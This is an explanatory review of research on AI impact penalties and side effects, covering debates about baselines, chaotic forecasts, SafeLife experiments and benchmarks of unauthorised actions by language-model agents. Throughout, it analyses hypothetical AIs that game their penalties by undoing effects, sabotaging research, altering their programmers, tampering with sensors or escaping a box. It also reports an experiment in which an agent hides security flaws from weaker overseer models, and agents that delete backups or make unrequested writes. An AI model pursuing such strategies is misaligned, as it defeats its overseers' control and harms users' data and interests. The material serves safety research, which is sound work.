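Lindner and colleagues conclude that the deviation measure has to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane, since the same chaotic process can produce both and people mind only the hurricane. A measure of the agent's own opportunities counts only changes to what the agent can do. It therefore excludes rain that doesn't affect the robot, but also a hurricane that destroys a distant city without damaging the robot's charger.

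## Whether comparing forecasts solves the problem of growing differences

Armstrong's advice to estimate two forecasts before subtracting them comes from *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 LessWrong post in which he asked for help with the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that growing differences would still defeat the proposal, and that an AI with a huge penalty for changing the world would end up exerting a great deal of power over it. A commenter the others call Paul, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defended using forecasts.

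The post describes a master AI whose single action is to write the code for a disciple AI, which then makes paperclips in a factory. The code travels along a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The penalty compares the master's forecasts of the world with and without the code.

### The sneeze that saves Florida

In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks a question-answering AI whether a computer program will ever stop running. The AI answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

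This is offsetting of an unintended effect. It requires a baseline that preserves the old course of the world, as the never-switched-on and initial inaction baselines do. The stepwise baseline avoids it because the next idle copy starts after the sneeze, so Florida survives in that forecast too. In 2012, one commenter came close to the stepwise baseline by suggesting that the AI apply the penalty to each subgoal separately, so that a large deliberate impact couldn't cancel a large accidental one. The commenter warned that the AI would need well-defined subgoals and would have to keep them while modifying itself.

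Christiano pointed out that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task reward can't exceed 1, the AI will never accept an expected penalty above 1. The designer needs a measure that gives drastic plans a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful plan a penalty smaller than its reward. Yudkowsky doubted that any measure could do this, because "physics is just not that stable". Even switching transistors inside a sealed box disturbs the world outside, and the disturbance grows.

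Christiano answered that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. Moving electrons may change next year's weather, but it hardly changes the probability the AI gives to any particular claim about that weather.

### Hurricanes and parity

To make the argument precise, Christiano suggested treating a hurricane as the parity of a million events, so it forms if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event then always changes whether the hurricane forms, but it may barely change the forecast.

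Suppose the AI controls one event and predicts each of n others, which are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ of being right. Changing the controlled event shifts the AI's probability of a hurricane by

**(2p₁ − 1) · (2p₂ − 1) · … · (2pₙ − 1)**

With one other event, predicted with 90% confidence, a sneeze moves the probability of a hurricane from 0.9 to 0.1, a shift of 0.8. Each further event has a one-in-ten chance of reversing the result, which multiplies the shift by another 0.8. With 20 other events, the shift is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, so the sneeze moves the probability from about 50.6% to 49.4%. A paired comparison of the histories with and without the sneeze still gives the maximum difference of 1.

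The shift depends heavily on how well the AI predicts the other events:

| Confidence in each prediction | 20 other events | 1,000 other events |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.012 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.000000002 |
| 99.99% | 0.996 | 0.82 |

With a million other events, the AI could make only about one mistake in three million predictions if the shift were to reach 0.5.

A commenter called wedrifid objected that a background probability of hurricanes reflects only someone's ignorance. In Yudkowsky's story, the laws of physics produce a hurricane if the sneeze doesn't happen and no hurricane if it does. Wedrifid also corrected Christiano's claim that the sneeze gives the AI information only if the AI knows nearly everything about nearly all the other events. Some information about every one of them is enough. The formula supports this correction, since the shift is zero only if the AI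 assigns a probability of one half to at least one of the other events. But it also supports Christiano's reply that the shift shrinks exponentially, and the difference between zero and 2 to the power of minus a billion has no practical use in a penalty.

Christiano thought that real randomness might help too. If quantum events decide tomorrow's coin toss, even an AI that knows everything about today can't change the odds by acting now. Yudkowsky was sceptical of a safety method that works in a quantum universe but not in a classical one, and asked to discuss only the AI's beliefs. If only beliefs count, the protection comes from the AI's ignorance and weakens as the AI becomes better informed.

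Parity is also an extreme case. Suppose instead that a hurricane forms when at least 11 of 21 events happen, and that 20 of them are fair coin tosses. The remaining event decides the outcome only when exactly ten of the others happen, which has a probability of 0.176. Because this event can cause a hurricane but never prevent one, no opposite effects cancel, and the forecast comparison also gives 0.176. With a million coin tosses, both comparisons give about 0.0008, which is small but far larger than one would expect from the parity model.

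Christiano said that the argument doesn't need exact parity, as long as the hurricane is sensitive enough to many different inputs. That is plausible for next year's weather. An election works more like the second model, so comparing forecasts gives a small penalty for influencing an election only when a single influence is unlikely to matter.

### One consequence the AI can foresee

Wedrifid then offered an example without a sneeze. Someone again asks the AI whether a program will stop, but this program stops only if a certain theorem is true. The AI sees that the theorem will help researchers understand a detail of applied physics, which will lead to a new technology for producing energy. It can't tell which of three courses history would then take, but each would be a large change.

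Suppose the AI puts the chance of the new technology within twenty years at 10% if it says nothing and 80% if it answers. If the tracked variables include the price of energy or the number of new power stations, the forecasts differ by about 0.7. Uncertainty about the three courses doesn't reduce this difference, because all three contain the technology.

Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that one predictable effect of this kind was enough to defeat the proposal. His own example would have been an answer that leads a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the AI goes to great lengths to reunite the couple. Arbital has a similar case in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths constant. None of these effects is chaotic, so comparing forecasts does not reduce the penalty for them.

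Whether the AI becomes useless or dangerous depends on whether it can gain by undoing the change its answer causes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the AI loses 2 per unit of difference, and answering creates a difference of 0.7. Answering then scores 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the AI prefers to say nothing. If it could answer and then sabotage the research, leaving a final difference of only 0.05, it would score 0.9. The never-switched-on and initial inaction baselines allow this strategy if the penalty depends on the final state. With the stepwise baseline and a forecast that extends to the new technology, the AI must either accept the penalty for answering or stay silent, because later sabotage would only add to the penalty.

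In Wedrifid's example, refusing to answer can also have effects, because it might show the researchers how important the question is. Someone replied in the thread that the researchers can't distinguish a refusal from an answer that the random event erased, so they react the same way in both worlds and the refusal incurs no penalty. But the refusal can still influence them. If the random event erases one answer in a million and the AI refuses one question in a hundred, a blank screen means a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the researchers will know which questions to study.

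### Penalising the worst moment

Armstrong's next defence was aimed at repairs. He proposed that the penalty should be the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI that seizes the world and later puts it back still pays for seizing it. If Aₜ is the value of a tracked variable at time t, the penalty is

**R = max |P(Aₜ | X) − P(Aₜ | ¬X)|**

with the maximum running over all variables, their possible values and all times. As before, X means that the signal gets through.

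Suppose a modest plan causes a deviation of 0.02 at each of 100 moments. A takeover causes a deviation of 0.8 at the first moment, then a careful restoration leaves 0.01 at each of the other 99.

| What the penalty counts | Modest plan | Takeover and restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average over all moments | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Largest deviation at any moment | 0.02 | 0.8 |

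Only the maximum makes the takeover worse than the modest plan.

The rule also does well on the two examples where the initial and stepwise baselines differed. With the initial inaction baseline, a robot that takes a vase off a conveyor belt immediately causes a deviation of 0.1. Putting the vase back doesn't lower the maximum, so the robot gains nothing by doing so. A robot that leaves the front door open still has a reason to close it before the wind breaks the vase inside, because closing it keeps the maximum from rising.

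This separation isn't perfect. If having a whole vase in place of a broken one counts as a deviation of 0.5, and a moved vase counts as only 0.1, the robot can lower its penalty by putting the vase back further along the belt, so that it breaks when it would have anyway. The rule also gives the robot no reason to clean up. A robot that has flooded a kitchen is penalized for the flood at its worst, and drying the floor doesn't reduce the penalty. Later deviations also add no penalty unless they exceed the old maximum. If a robot has to close a road for an hour, causing a deviation of 0.3, it can leave the road closed for a year without further penalty. The same fault appeared with unreachability, where breaking the second vase added nothing to the penalty for the first.

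A designer using the stepwise baseline doesn't need the maximum to discourage repairs, but could take the maximum distance within each inaction rollout and still add up the penalties for separate actions. Dropping a vase that takes fifty steps to land would then incur a penalty of 1, compared with about 0.105 under the discounted rollout at γ = 0.9. This works only if the rollouts are forecasts. In a paired comparison on the doubling map, the distance gets close to its largest possible value at some point in any long rollout, whatever the agent did.

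### Variables that only large actions move

The second part of Armstrong's defence was to choose a great many variables that are too chaotic for the AI to predict how a small action would affect them, but predictable enough for a large action to show. At least one should also react if the AI misbehaves. The Dow Jones average might be too predictable. If the company that built the AI is about to sell shares to the public, the AI can foresee that a successful trial will move the market. The market's volatility might be harder to predict.

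If the AI can foresee its effect on even one of these variables, the maximum makes the penalty large and the AI does nothing. Armstrong considered this safe, but it may also make the AI useless, and adding variables makes that more likely. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to foresee how making paperclips will affect any given variable. With 100 variables, it has about a 10% chance of being able to foresee at least one effect. With 10,000, this is almost certain. Armstrong called his requirements a tall order, though his main worry was that there might not be enough suitable variables to cover every way of misbehaving.

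One commenter still thought the plan was magical thinking after Armstrong explained it. An AI doesn't have direct access to the amount of iron in the atmosphere, only to sensors and its own estimates, and it could tamper with either. Armstrong replied that iron is much easier to define than love, and that an imperfect definition would do as long as it picked out something real that a misbehaving AI would disturb. His reply answers the worry about definitions better than the worry about tampering.

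Armstrong also admitted that he wouldn't know where to begin looking for a way around a few million constraints. This didn't reassure another commenter, because a complicated design can have faults that are hard to see. The commenter proposed an experiment in which a group of people builds a network of constraints and a much cleverer person looks for a loophole, and expected any one attempt to fail but some attempt to succeed eventually. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeded.

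*The mathematics of reduced impact* describes a different idea that depends less on the list. The AI would compare how much each known fact matters to the forecasts, rather than comparing the forecasts directly. In a world without a powerful AI, the name of the next president matters more than an obscure way to hack the human mind with lights and sounds. If an AI is about to take over, the order reverses. The penalty would measure such reversals, so the AI could use only facts that were going to be important anyway, and only to the same degree.

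Chaos is a problem for this version too if the AI knows too much. To an observer who could track every particle, the species of a plant in Armstrong's garden would matter as much as the name of the president, because the species affects the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes. Armstrong therefore relied on the AI to work with averages such as temperature and pressure, and expected the measure to be more useful the less detailed the AI's model of the world was.

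### One hour in a box

Christiano's own version avoids most foreseeable consequences by ending the comparison early. The AI runs in a well-insulated box with a small memory register for its answer. A random switch determines whether its actions have any effect. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except the register, and after an hour they take the register out and read it. The penalty compares forecasts of the world outside the box only during that hour.

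The new energy technology no longer counts toward the penalty, because the researchers learn the answer after the comparison has ended, so the AI has no reason to prevent the technology or hide the answer. It still has a reason not to break out during the hour, since that would visibly change the world outside.

Yudkowsky asked whether the proposal amounted to an AI that cares about nothing beyond the next hour, can output only a few bits, and gets blown up afterwards. As far as he could tell, none of the safety came from the impact measure. He asked for a case where the simple version would fail and Christiano's would succeed.

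Christiano described an AI whose goal is to make its operators press a reward button within the hour. Without a penalty, it might break out and kill everyone to secure the reward. The penalty discourages this, but Christiano agreed that it only formalises the instruction to stay in the box. He had defended the penalty to show that disturbances from moving electrons weren't a serious objection, and he doubted that anyone could define the box or the hour precisely enough for an AI.

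The penalty does not cover the remaining dangers. The AI could choose a harmful answer, and only the size of the register limits the damage. It could also release machines that wait for an hour before acting, although Christiano thought it would be hard to release them without some predictable effect during the hour.

Yudkowsky's criticism is mostly right, and the time limit also makes the choice between forecasts and paired histories less important. A tiny disturbance has little time to grow in an hour, so paired histories would also differ little in most large-scale variables. A designer could add the same limit to any inaction baseline, but the penalty would then miss delayed harm, whichever baseline they chose.

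Another proposal in the thread keeps the longer comparison but exempts the answer from the penalty. Its baseline is a world in which a trivial program waits a while, then prints the same answer as the AI. Both worlds then contain the new technology, so the penalty covers only what the AI does apart from answering. Armstrong later used the same kind of exemption for the comet's coordinates.

### Counting only what the agent can foresee

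Naiff and Goel conclude more generally that impact should mean predictable impact, judged by the agent's own model of the world. People talking informally about side effects usually mean effects that someone could have predicted to some extent.

Naiff and Goel's sample formula, the expected size of the largest gap in any one variable, doesn't meet this requirement because it measures the distance before averaging. For the hurricane that might strike any of ten stretches of coast, it gives 0.9 instead of 0. Their framework allows other ways of comparing the features, so a designer could average first.

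Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with the agent's picture of it, as with the poison whose victims are unknown. Counting total deaths helps when that total is otherwise predictable, but in a large city it isn't. Suppose about 10,000 people die each year, with a standard deviation of 100, and the poison kills ten more. The forecasts of total deaths with and without the poison overlap almost completely, with a total variation distance of only about 0.04. Comparing the average number of deaths gives a difference of exactly ten, however noisy the total is, but someone has to decide that deaths belong on the list and how much each should count.

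The agent may also prefer not to find out. Suppose a robot pours cleaning fluid into a drain that leads to one of ten ponds, where it will kill the fish. If the penalty is the largest change in any single pond's chance of losing its fish, the robot receives 0.1 when it doesn't know which pond is connected and 1 when it has looked at a plan of the pipes. More generally, let y be something the agent could learn before acting, with probability p(y), and let P_y and Q_y be the probabilities of some outcome with and without the action once the agent knows y. Then

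**|Σ p(y) · (P_y − Q_y)| ≤ Σ p(y) · |P_y − Q_y|**

The left side is the difference if the agent acts without learning y, and the right side is the average difference if it learns y first. For a fixed action, learning more can't reduce the average penalty and often increases it. Learning more might still help the robot find a drain that leads nowhere important, so the incentive to stay ignorant is strongest when no less disruptive action is available.

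This problem affects every baseline, because it comes from the forecasts. The stepwise baseline takes into account what the agent learns between actions, which protects the pedestrian in the ambulance's way but not the victims of a poison already in the water, because by then the new baseline includes the poison.

Forecasts handle deliberate steering much better than paired comparisons do. If an AI steers the hurricane to a chosen stretch of coast, the forecast chance of a hit there rises from 10% to nearly 100%, a change of about 0.9. This is true for either inaction baseline and for the never-switched-on baseline.

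A penalty based on the largest change in any one variable can still miss many weak influences. Suppose an AI raises the chance of its preferred result by one percentage point in each of 1,000 independent contests that were otherwise even. The largest change in any one variable is 0.01, but the expected number of contests with the AI's preferred result rises by ten. Comparing forecasts of that total gives a distance of about 0.25. With the stepwise baseline, the penalties also add up to 10 if the AI influences each contest with a separate action, even if each comparison takes only the largest change. A single action that influences all the contests at once would incur a penalty of only 0.01.

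Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could also exploit the definition of doing nothing. If inaction carries no penalty, the AI will choose something that counts as inaction and use whatever the definition leaves open, such as the timing of its display or the radiation from its circuits. The master AI of the 2012 post can do this because the random event erases its code only after it has finished thinking. Its thinking happens in both worlds, so the comparison cancels the effects of that thinking. Armstrong and Levinstein's later design interrupts the activation signal instead, so the baseline contains no thinking and the penalty counts those effects. The initial and stepwise inaction baselines have the same weakness whenever one no-op covers several physically different ways of being idle.

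### When the forecaster improves

A penalty based on the agent's beliefs changes as the agent learns. In the parity model with 20 other events, the same sneeze incurs a penalty of 0.012 at 90% confidence and 0.67 at 99%. Suppose the task earns 0.9 and the penalty is multiplied by 2. At 90% confidence, doing the task scores about 0.88, so the agent does it. At 99%, doing the task would score about −0.44, so the agent does nothing.

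Arbital warns that such changes may appear only after an AI has become too capable for people to shut down. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for each newly predictable effect would then push the AI towards inaction. The never-switched-on and initial inaction baselines would also give it a reason to reverse the effects it can now foresee, and its better predictions would help it do so.

The designer could calculate the penalty with a fixed forecaster that never learns. This keeps the penalty stable, but the agent may become better at predicting than the forecaster. An agent that can predict all 20 events perfectly can control whether Florida gets a hurricane and receive a penalty of only 0.012. The fixed forecaster has to be weak enough to leave chaotic effects out of the penalty, but strong enough to detect when the agent is exploiting them.

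Small test worlds can't show how well this would work. One reader of *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested trying the idea in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI would control a five-by-five patch, and the program would run the game with and without it. A change spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction, so after 100 steps the AI could affect a square of 205 by 205 cells. But the game has no randomness, so an AI that knows the whole board makes perfect forecasts, and comparing them gives the same result as the paired comparison.

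### Making the world easier to leave alone

An agent can also lower its penalty by making the world less sensitive to its actions. In Arbital's weather-control example, an AI has to paint cars in a first round and do another task in a second. It puts nanomachines in the paint that quietly build a weather-control system. The system keeps the AI's actions in the second round from disturbing the weather, though it doesn't reduce the impact of the first.

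Suppose the AI can foresee that each task will change the weather enough to lose it 0.1 points, and that building the control system would lose it 1 point but prevent all later disturbances. Building the system isn't worthwhile for a single task, but over 50 tasks it loses the AI 1 point and prevents a loss of 5. An AI that can't predict the weather has no such incentive, because a forecast comparison doesn't penalize it for chaotic changes. The incentive therefore grows with the AI's ability to predict, an ability it probably also needs to control the weather.

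The stepwise baseline permits this trade. Once the AI has built the system, each new comparison world, in which the AI does nothing from then on, also contains the system, so the calm weather causes no further deviation. With the initial inaction or never-switched-on baseline, the weather in the comparison world remains uncontrolled, and calming the real weather would add to the penalty at every later step. Under those baselines, the AI can lower its penalty by using the system to reproduce the baseline's weather.

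If Armstrong's maximum applies across all the tasks, the control system no longer reduces the penalty in the stepwise example. The largest deviation is 0.1 without the control system and 1 with it, so the AI leaves the weather alone. It would reconsider if the disturbances accumulated until one of them exceeded 1.

People's reactions to the AI are another source of sensitivity. Arbital describes an AI that alters its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had remained idle. The danger is mainly with the initial inaction and never-switched-on baselines, which keep the programmers' old behaviour as the standard. The stepwise baseline includes their reactions once they have happened, but an AI that plans across several tasks could still persuade them to assign it tasks with less impact.

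Limiting the AI's planning to one task at a time would remove the reason to invest in weather control or gentler assignments. It would also stop the AI from considering how its present actions affect the impact of later tasks. Arbital gives the example of an AI that builds a backup agent during the first task. During the second task, each agent is the other's backup, so both count their own impact as close to zero. An AI that looked ahead would count the backup against its plan during the first task, but the same foresight would give it a reason to control the weather.

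## Tests in larger simulated worlds and with language-model agents

Each gridworld in the early experiments had one known side effect, which happened immediately. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released a harder test, SafeLife, in 2019 with the paper *SafeLife 1.0*. Its boards follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours. Removing one cell can therefore start changes that spread far from the agent.

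The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns, which earn it nothing, often lie in the way, and a careless agent destroys them. Some boards also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

### Scoring against a board without the agent

To score an episode, the program runs a copy of the board without the agent for the same number of steps, which is the initial inaction baseline. It then lets both boards run for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds a given type of cell:

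**ρ(x) = (number of recorded states in which square x holds that type) / 1,000**

The score is the earth mover's distance between the two maps of ρ, meaning the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Moving one cell's worth of density by k squares adds tanh(k/5) to the total, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and almost 1 for long distances. Creating or removing one cell's worth adds 1. Permanently destroying a two-by-two block of green cells therefore scores 4, while shifting the block one square sideways scores about 0.76.

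The averaging keeps random change from dominating the score. Suppose a square in a yellow region is alive 30% of the time. Two unrelated snapshots differ at that square 42% of the time, whatever the agent did. But over 1,000 steps, the square's average is close to 0.3 on both boards, so the difference nearly disappears. A destroyed green cell still affects the score because its average falls from 1 to 0. The extra steps also serve as an inaction rollout, so the score includes damage that appears after the agent has finished.

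This method averages before subtracting, as a forecast comparison does, but it averages over only one run of each board. Wainwright and Eckersley assume that the boards are roughly ergodic, meaning that one long run passes through the same mix of states as many separate runs would. A yellow region that keeps changing fits this assumption, but a disturbance that settles permanently may not. Suppose the disturbance ends as a four-cell block in one of ten widely separated places, each equally likely with or without the agent. The block then usually ends up in different places on the two boards, as with the hurricane that might strike any of ten stretches of coast, and the score is about 4 even though the forecasts are the same.

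Averaging each square separately also ignores the relationship between squares. If two cells used to be alive at the same moments and now alternate, each is still alive half the time, so the score stays at zero. The score also excludes damage that heals before the recording starts. This is intentional for the yellow regions, which soon grow back.

### A penalty for leaving the starting state

Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to avoid green cells. During training, some of their agents lost λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state, a penalty that needs no simulation. The table gives average results on 100 test boards for two of the tasks, with each measure scaled by its largest possible value.

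| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green | Change to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Build patterns, no spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On boards without spawners, the penalty reduced damage with a modest loss in performance. On boards with spawners, it led the agent to interfere. The unpenalised agent's yellow score was about 0.1, which is sampling noise, so that agent had left the yellow regions much as they would have been without it. At λ = 0.5, the agent removed new yellow cells to bring the board back towards its starting state, and the yellow score rose to 0.91. At λ = 1.5, the agent did almost nothing useful.

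Another set of boards tested delayed effects directly. The agent only had to reach an exit, by walking through either fragile green patterns or yellow ones that regrow. Both routes disturb nearby cells at first, but only the green patterns stay damaged. With a penalty of just 0.1, the agent reached the exit in 6.7% of episodes, down from 64%, and did no less damage to green patterns.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

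Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The earlier gridworld tests used auxiliary reward functions that assigned a random reward to every state. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could never learn to pursue such a function.

The researchers had the agent learn an auxiliary goal instead. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to reduce each picture of the board to a single number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward and did not design it to relate to green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect, then 3.9 million steps learning its real task with the penalty.

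The penalty compared the auxiliary value of each action with that of a no-op, as the stepwise baseline does, but without an inaction rollout. One network estimated both values, so the program didn't have to simulate the board. Without a rollout, the penalty could miss damage that the agent was still able to prevent, as in the falling vase example.

Turner and colleagues also proved that changes the agent can quickly reverse have little effect on attainable values. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, then no reward function with values between 0 and 1 can differ in value between the two states by more than

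**(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)**

The experiments used γ = 0.97, which makes this limit 1 for k = 1 and about 8.8 for k = 10, while an irreversible change can make a difference of up to 33. The agent can therefore push a crate aside with little penalty.

The method was compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Side effects here mean changes to green cells relative to a board without the agent.

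| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Another agent received a penalty for differences from the starting state. On the three tasks without spawners, it earned less reward but did about as well on side effects in one task and better in the other two. Without spawners, the board changes little unless the agent acts, so the starting state is close to the inaction baseline. With spawners, this agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

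These results are good evidence against the starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself. They are weaker evidence about the two inaction baselines, because nobody ran the method with the initial inaction baseline. The two penalties also used different deviation measures, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap between their results. The success with spawners is encouraging for the problem of growing differences, since the random yellow cells didn't overwhelm the penalty. But the tests scored only green cells, most of which don't change unless something disturbs them.

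The method was also sensitive to its settings. When Turner and colleagues raised the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. Extra goals had helped in the gridworlds, and they could not explain the difference. They tested the agents on the boards used for training, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more boards.

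Researchers continued to use SafeLife for a while. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained agents on building and removal tasks, on still and changing boards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presented the 2020 experiments again. More recent work on side effects mostly uses language-model agents, although one 2025 study used a small grid.

### Rescuing someone from a vat

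Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based their test on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash the vats next to it, some of which may hold a trapped person, but it earns nothing for a rescue.

The side-effect penalty is a version of attainable utility preservation that keeps the stepwise comparison with a no-op but counts only losses. An empathy term makes the same comparison from the trapped person's position, using the agent's own value estimates, and counts both gains and losses. The agent can estimate the value of that position because it sometimes enters a vat during training and cannot leave until the episode ends.

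In a world with one person in a vat on the agent's path, an agent with the penalty alone left 99.7% of vats whole but rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. In the same layout without a person, the agent with both terms left 99.2% of vats whole, compared with 0.7% for an agent with the empathy term alone.

In the rescue, the default outcome is bad. If the agent does nothing, the vat stays whole and the person stays trapped, so the penalty discourages the one action that would help. The empathy term corrects this by adding information about whose situation matters. In the world with a trapped person and other vats to avoid, adding the penalty to the empathy term saved no extra vats, with 51.9% surviving under both terms and 56.1% under empathy alone. Tong and colleagues tried no other baseline. In their environment, which they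 acknowledge is too simple, vats break immediately and people never move.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. A group of overseers, such as smaller language models, scores each action the agent proposes. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

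**U(s, a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|**

where U is the agent's own rating, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action that takes the place of the no-op. After each action, the program observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

**new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)**

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action.

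If λ starts at λ₀ and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches some value L, then the average loss over T actions is at most

**α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / T**

For example, with L = 3, λ₀ = 0 and the settings above, the limit is about 8.7% after 300 actions and falls toward 5% as the agent continues. If the program receives reports of losses up to D actions late, the limit rises by D/T, so a delay of 20 actions would add 6.7 percentage points here. The guarantee requires the default action to be harmless and every loss to be reported to the program eventually, so it doesn't cover a leak that nobody traces to the agent.

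Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software bugs. For each bug, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it and four random files. The default was the low-effort patch, which the agent wrote in at most four turns.

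| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Adjusted penalty, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Adjusted penalty, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate followed the target closely, but keeping it low greatly limited how many bugs the agent fixed. At α = 0.05, the agent's fix rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than if it had always used the default. The medium-effort patches never contained a planted flaw, so always choosing those would also have kept the harm rate at zero.

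In text-based adventure games, the player has no option to do nothing, so the default was the available action that a language model judged to have the fewest ethical violations. In one game, with a target of 10%, the penalty reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9% and the reward from 54 to 49.

The researchers also tried four rules for choosing the default in the software test. With a target of 10%, the rates of flawed patches were between 9.8% and 11.1%. The choice of default may still matter, because the program keeps adjusting λ until the rate is near the target, so a poor default may instead lead to fewer fixed bugs. Some of these rules could also select the flawed patch as the default, which would violate the guarantee's main assumption.

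A separate gridworld test compared the method with a fixed penalty weight. A robot crossed a field where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. The robot earned a reward of 70 with the adjusted penalty and 62 with the fixed one, at nearly equal rates of harm (about 23%). The fixed weight made the robot wait too long in winter. Standing still was the default, though it can cause harm under the test's definition when an animal appears in the robot's square.

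### Unrequested changes on computers

Benchmarks for computer-using agents don't usually mention baselines, but any rule for counting unrequested changes implies one. The simplest rule is to compare the system before and after the agent's work, as Do and colleagues did with the files left by coding agents.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran 9,468 trials in which small language models worked on nine kinds of database. They compared protected records before and after each trial, then tried to restore whatever was missing with the database's own tools. They counted only the losses they could not reverse, so the measure resembles unreachability. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent losses ranged from zero (of 432) on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before deleting a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite.

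In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. A before-and-after comparison shows that the copy is gone, but not whether the user asked for its removal.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead gives each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks a list of the writes that the user has authorised. A program extracts every successful write from the agent's record and counts any write outside the list as a side effect, apart from a few kinds of bookkeeping. When a request is ambiguous, the list is empty and the agent should ask a question before changing anything.

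Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs contained an unauthorised write. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% between models. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorised write. Telling three of the models to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised writes by 52–71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13–17 percentage points.

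Checking against a list requires no simulation and never penalises the agent for someone else's edits. But someone has to write a list for every task, and people may disagree about what it should contain. Human reviewers who checked the benchmark's judgements reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can foresee every unwanted action, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart, and adds a separate review of everything the agent did. *LPS-Bench* (2026) judges the whole course of a task as well as its outcome. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts changes that go beyond the user's intent. All three rely on a judgement of what the user wanted.

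For a task that only asks for information, the list is empty and no judgement is needed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found unrequested writes in 9 of 465 such tasks for an agent that used a command line, and in 2 of 466 for one that used ready-made tools. The paper's ordinary scoring checks only that the requested result exists, so an agent that also creates a second record would pass.

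### Which benchmarks test delayed or spreading effects?

Few of these benchmarks include effects that spread or appear later. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* notes that an unintended write in its tasks affects one record and can't cause further changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* has a category called cascade harm, but it covers extra actions by the agent, such as sending invitations nobody requested. Kaya and colleagues planned a test of delayed damage, in which a changed setting would delete data later, but marked it not applicable to the four databases in their scripted tests.

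Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) present the clearest test of spreading effects in *World of Workflows*. They built a business system with more than 4,000 automatic rules and 55 workflows that agents can't see. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment gives the employee too many items, so a workflow lowers their security clearance. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that requires the old clearance. The agent sees only a message that each assignment succeeded.

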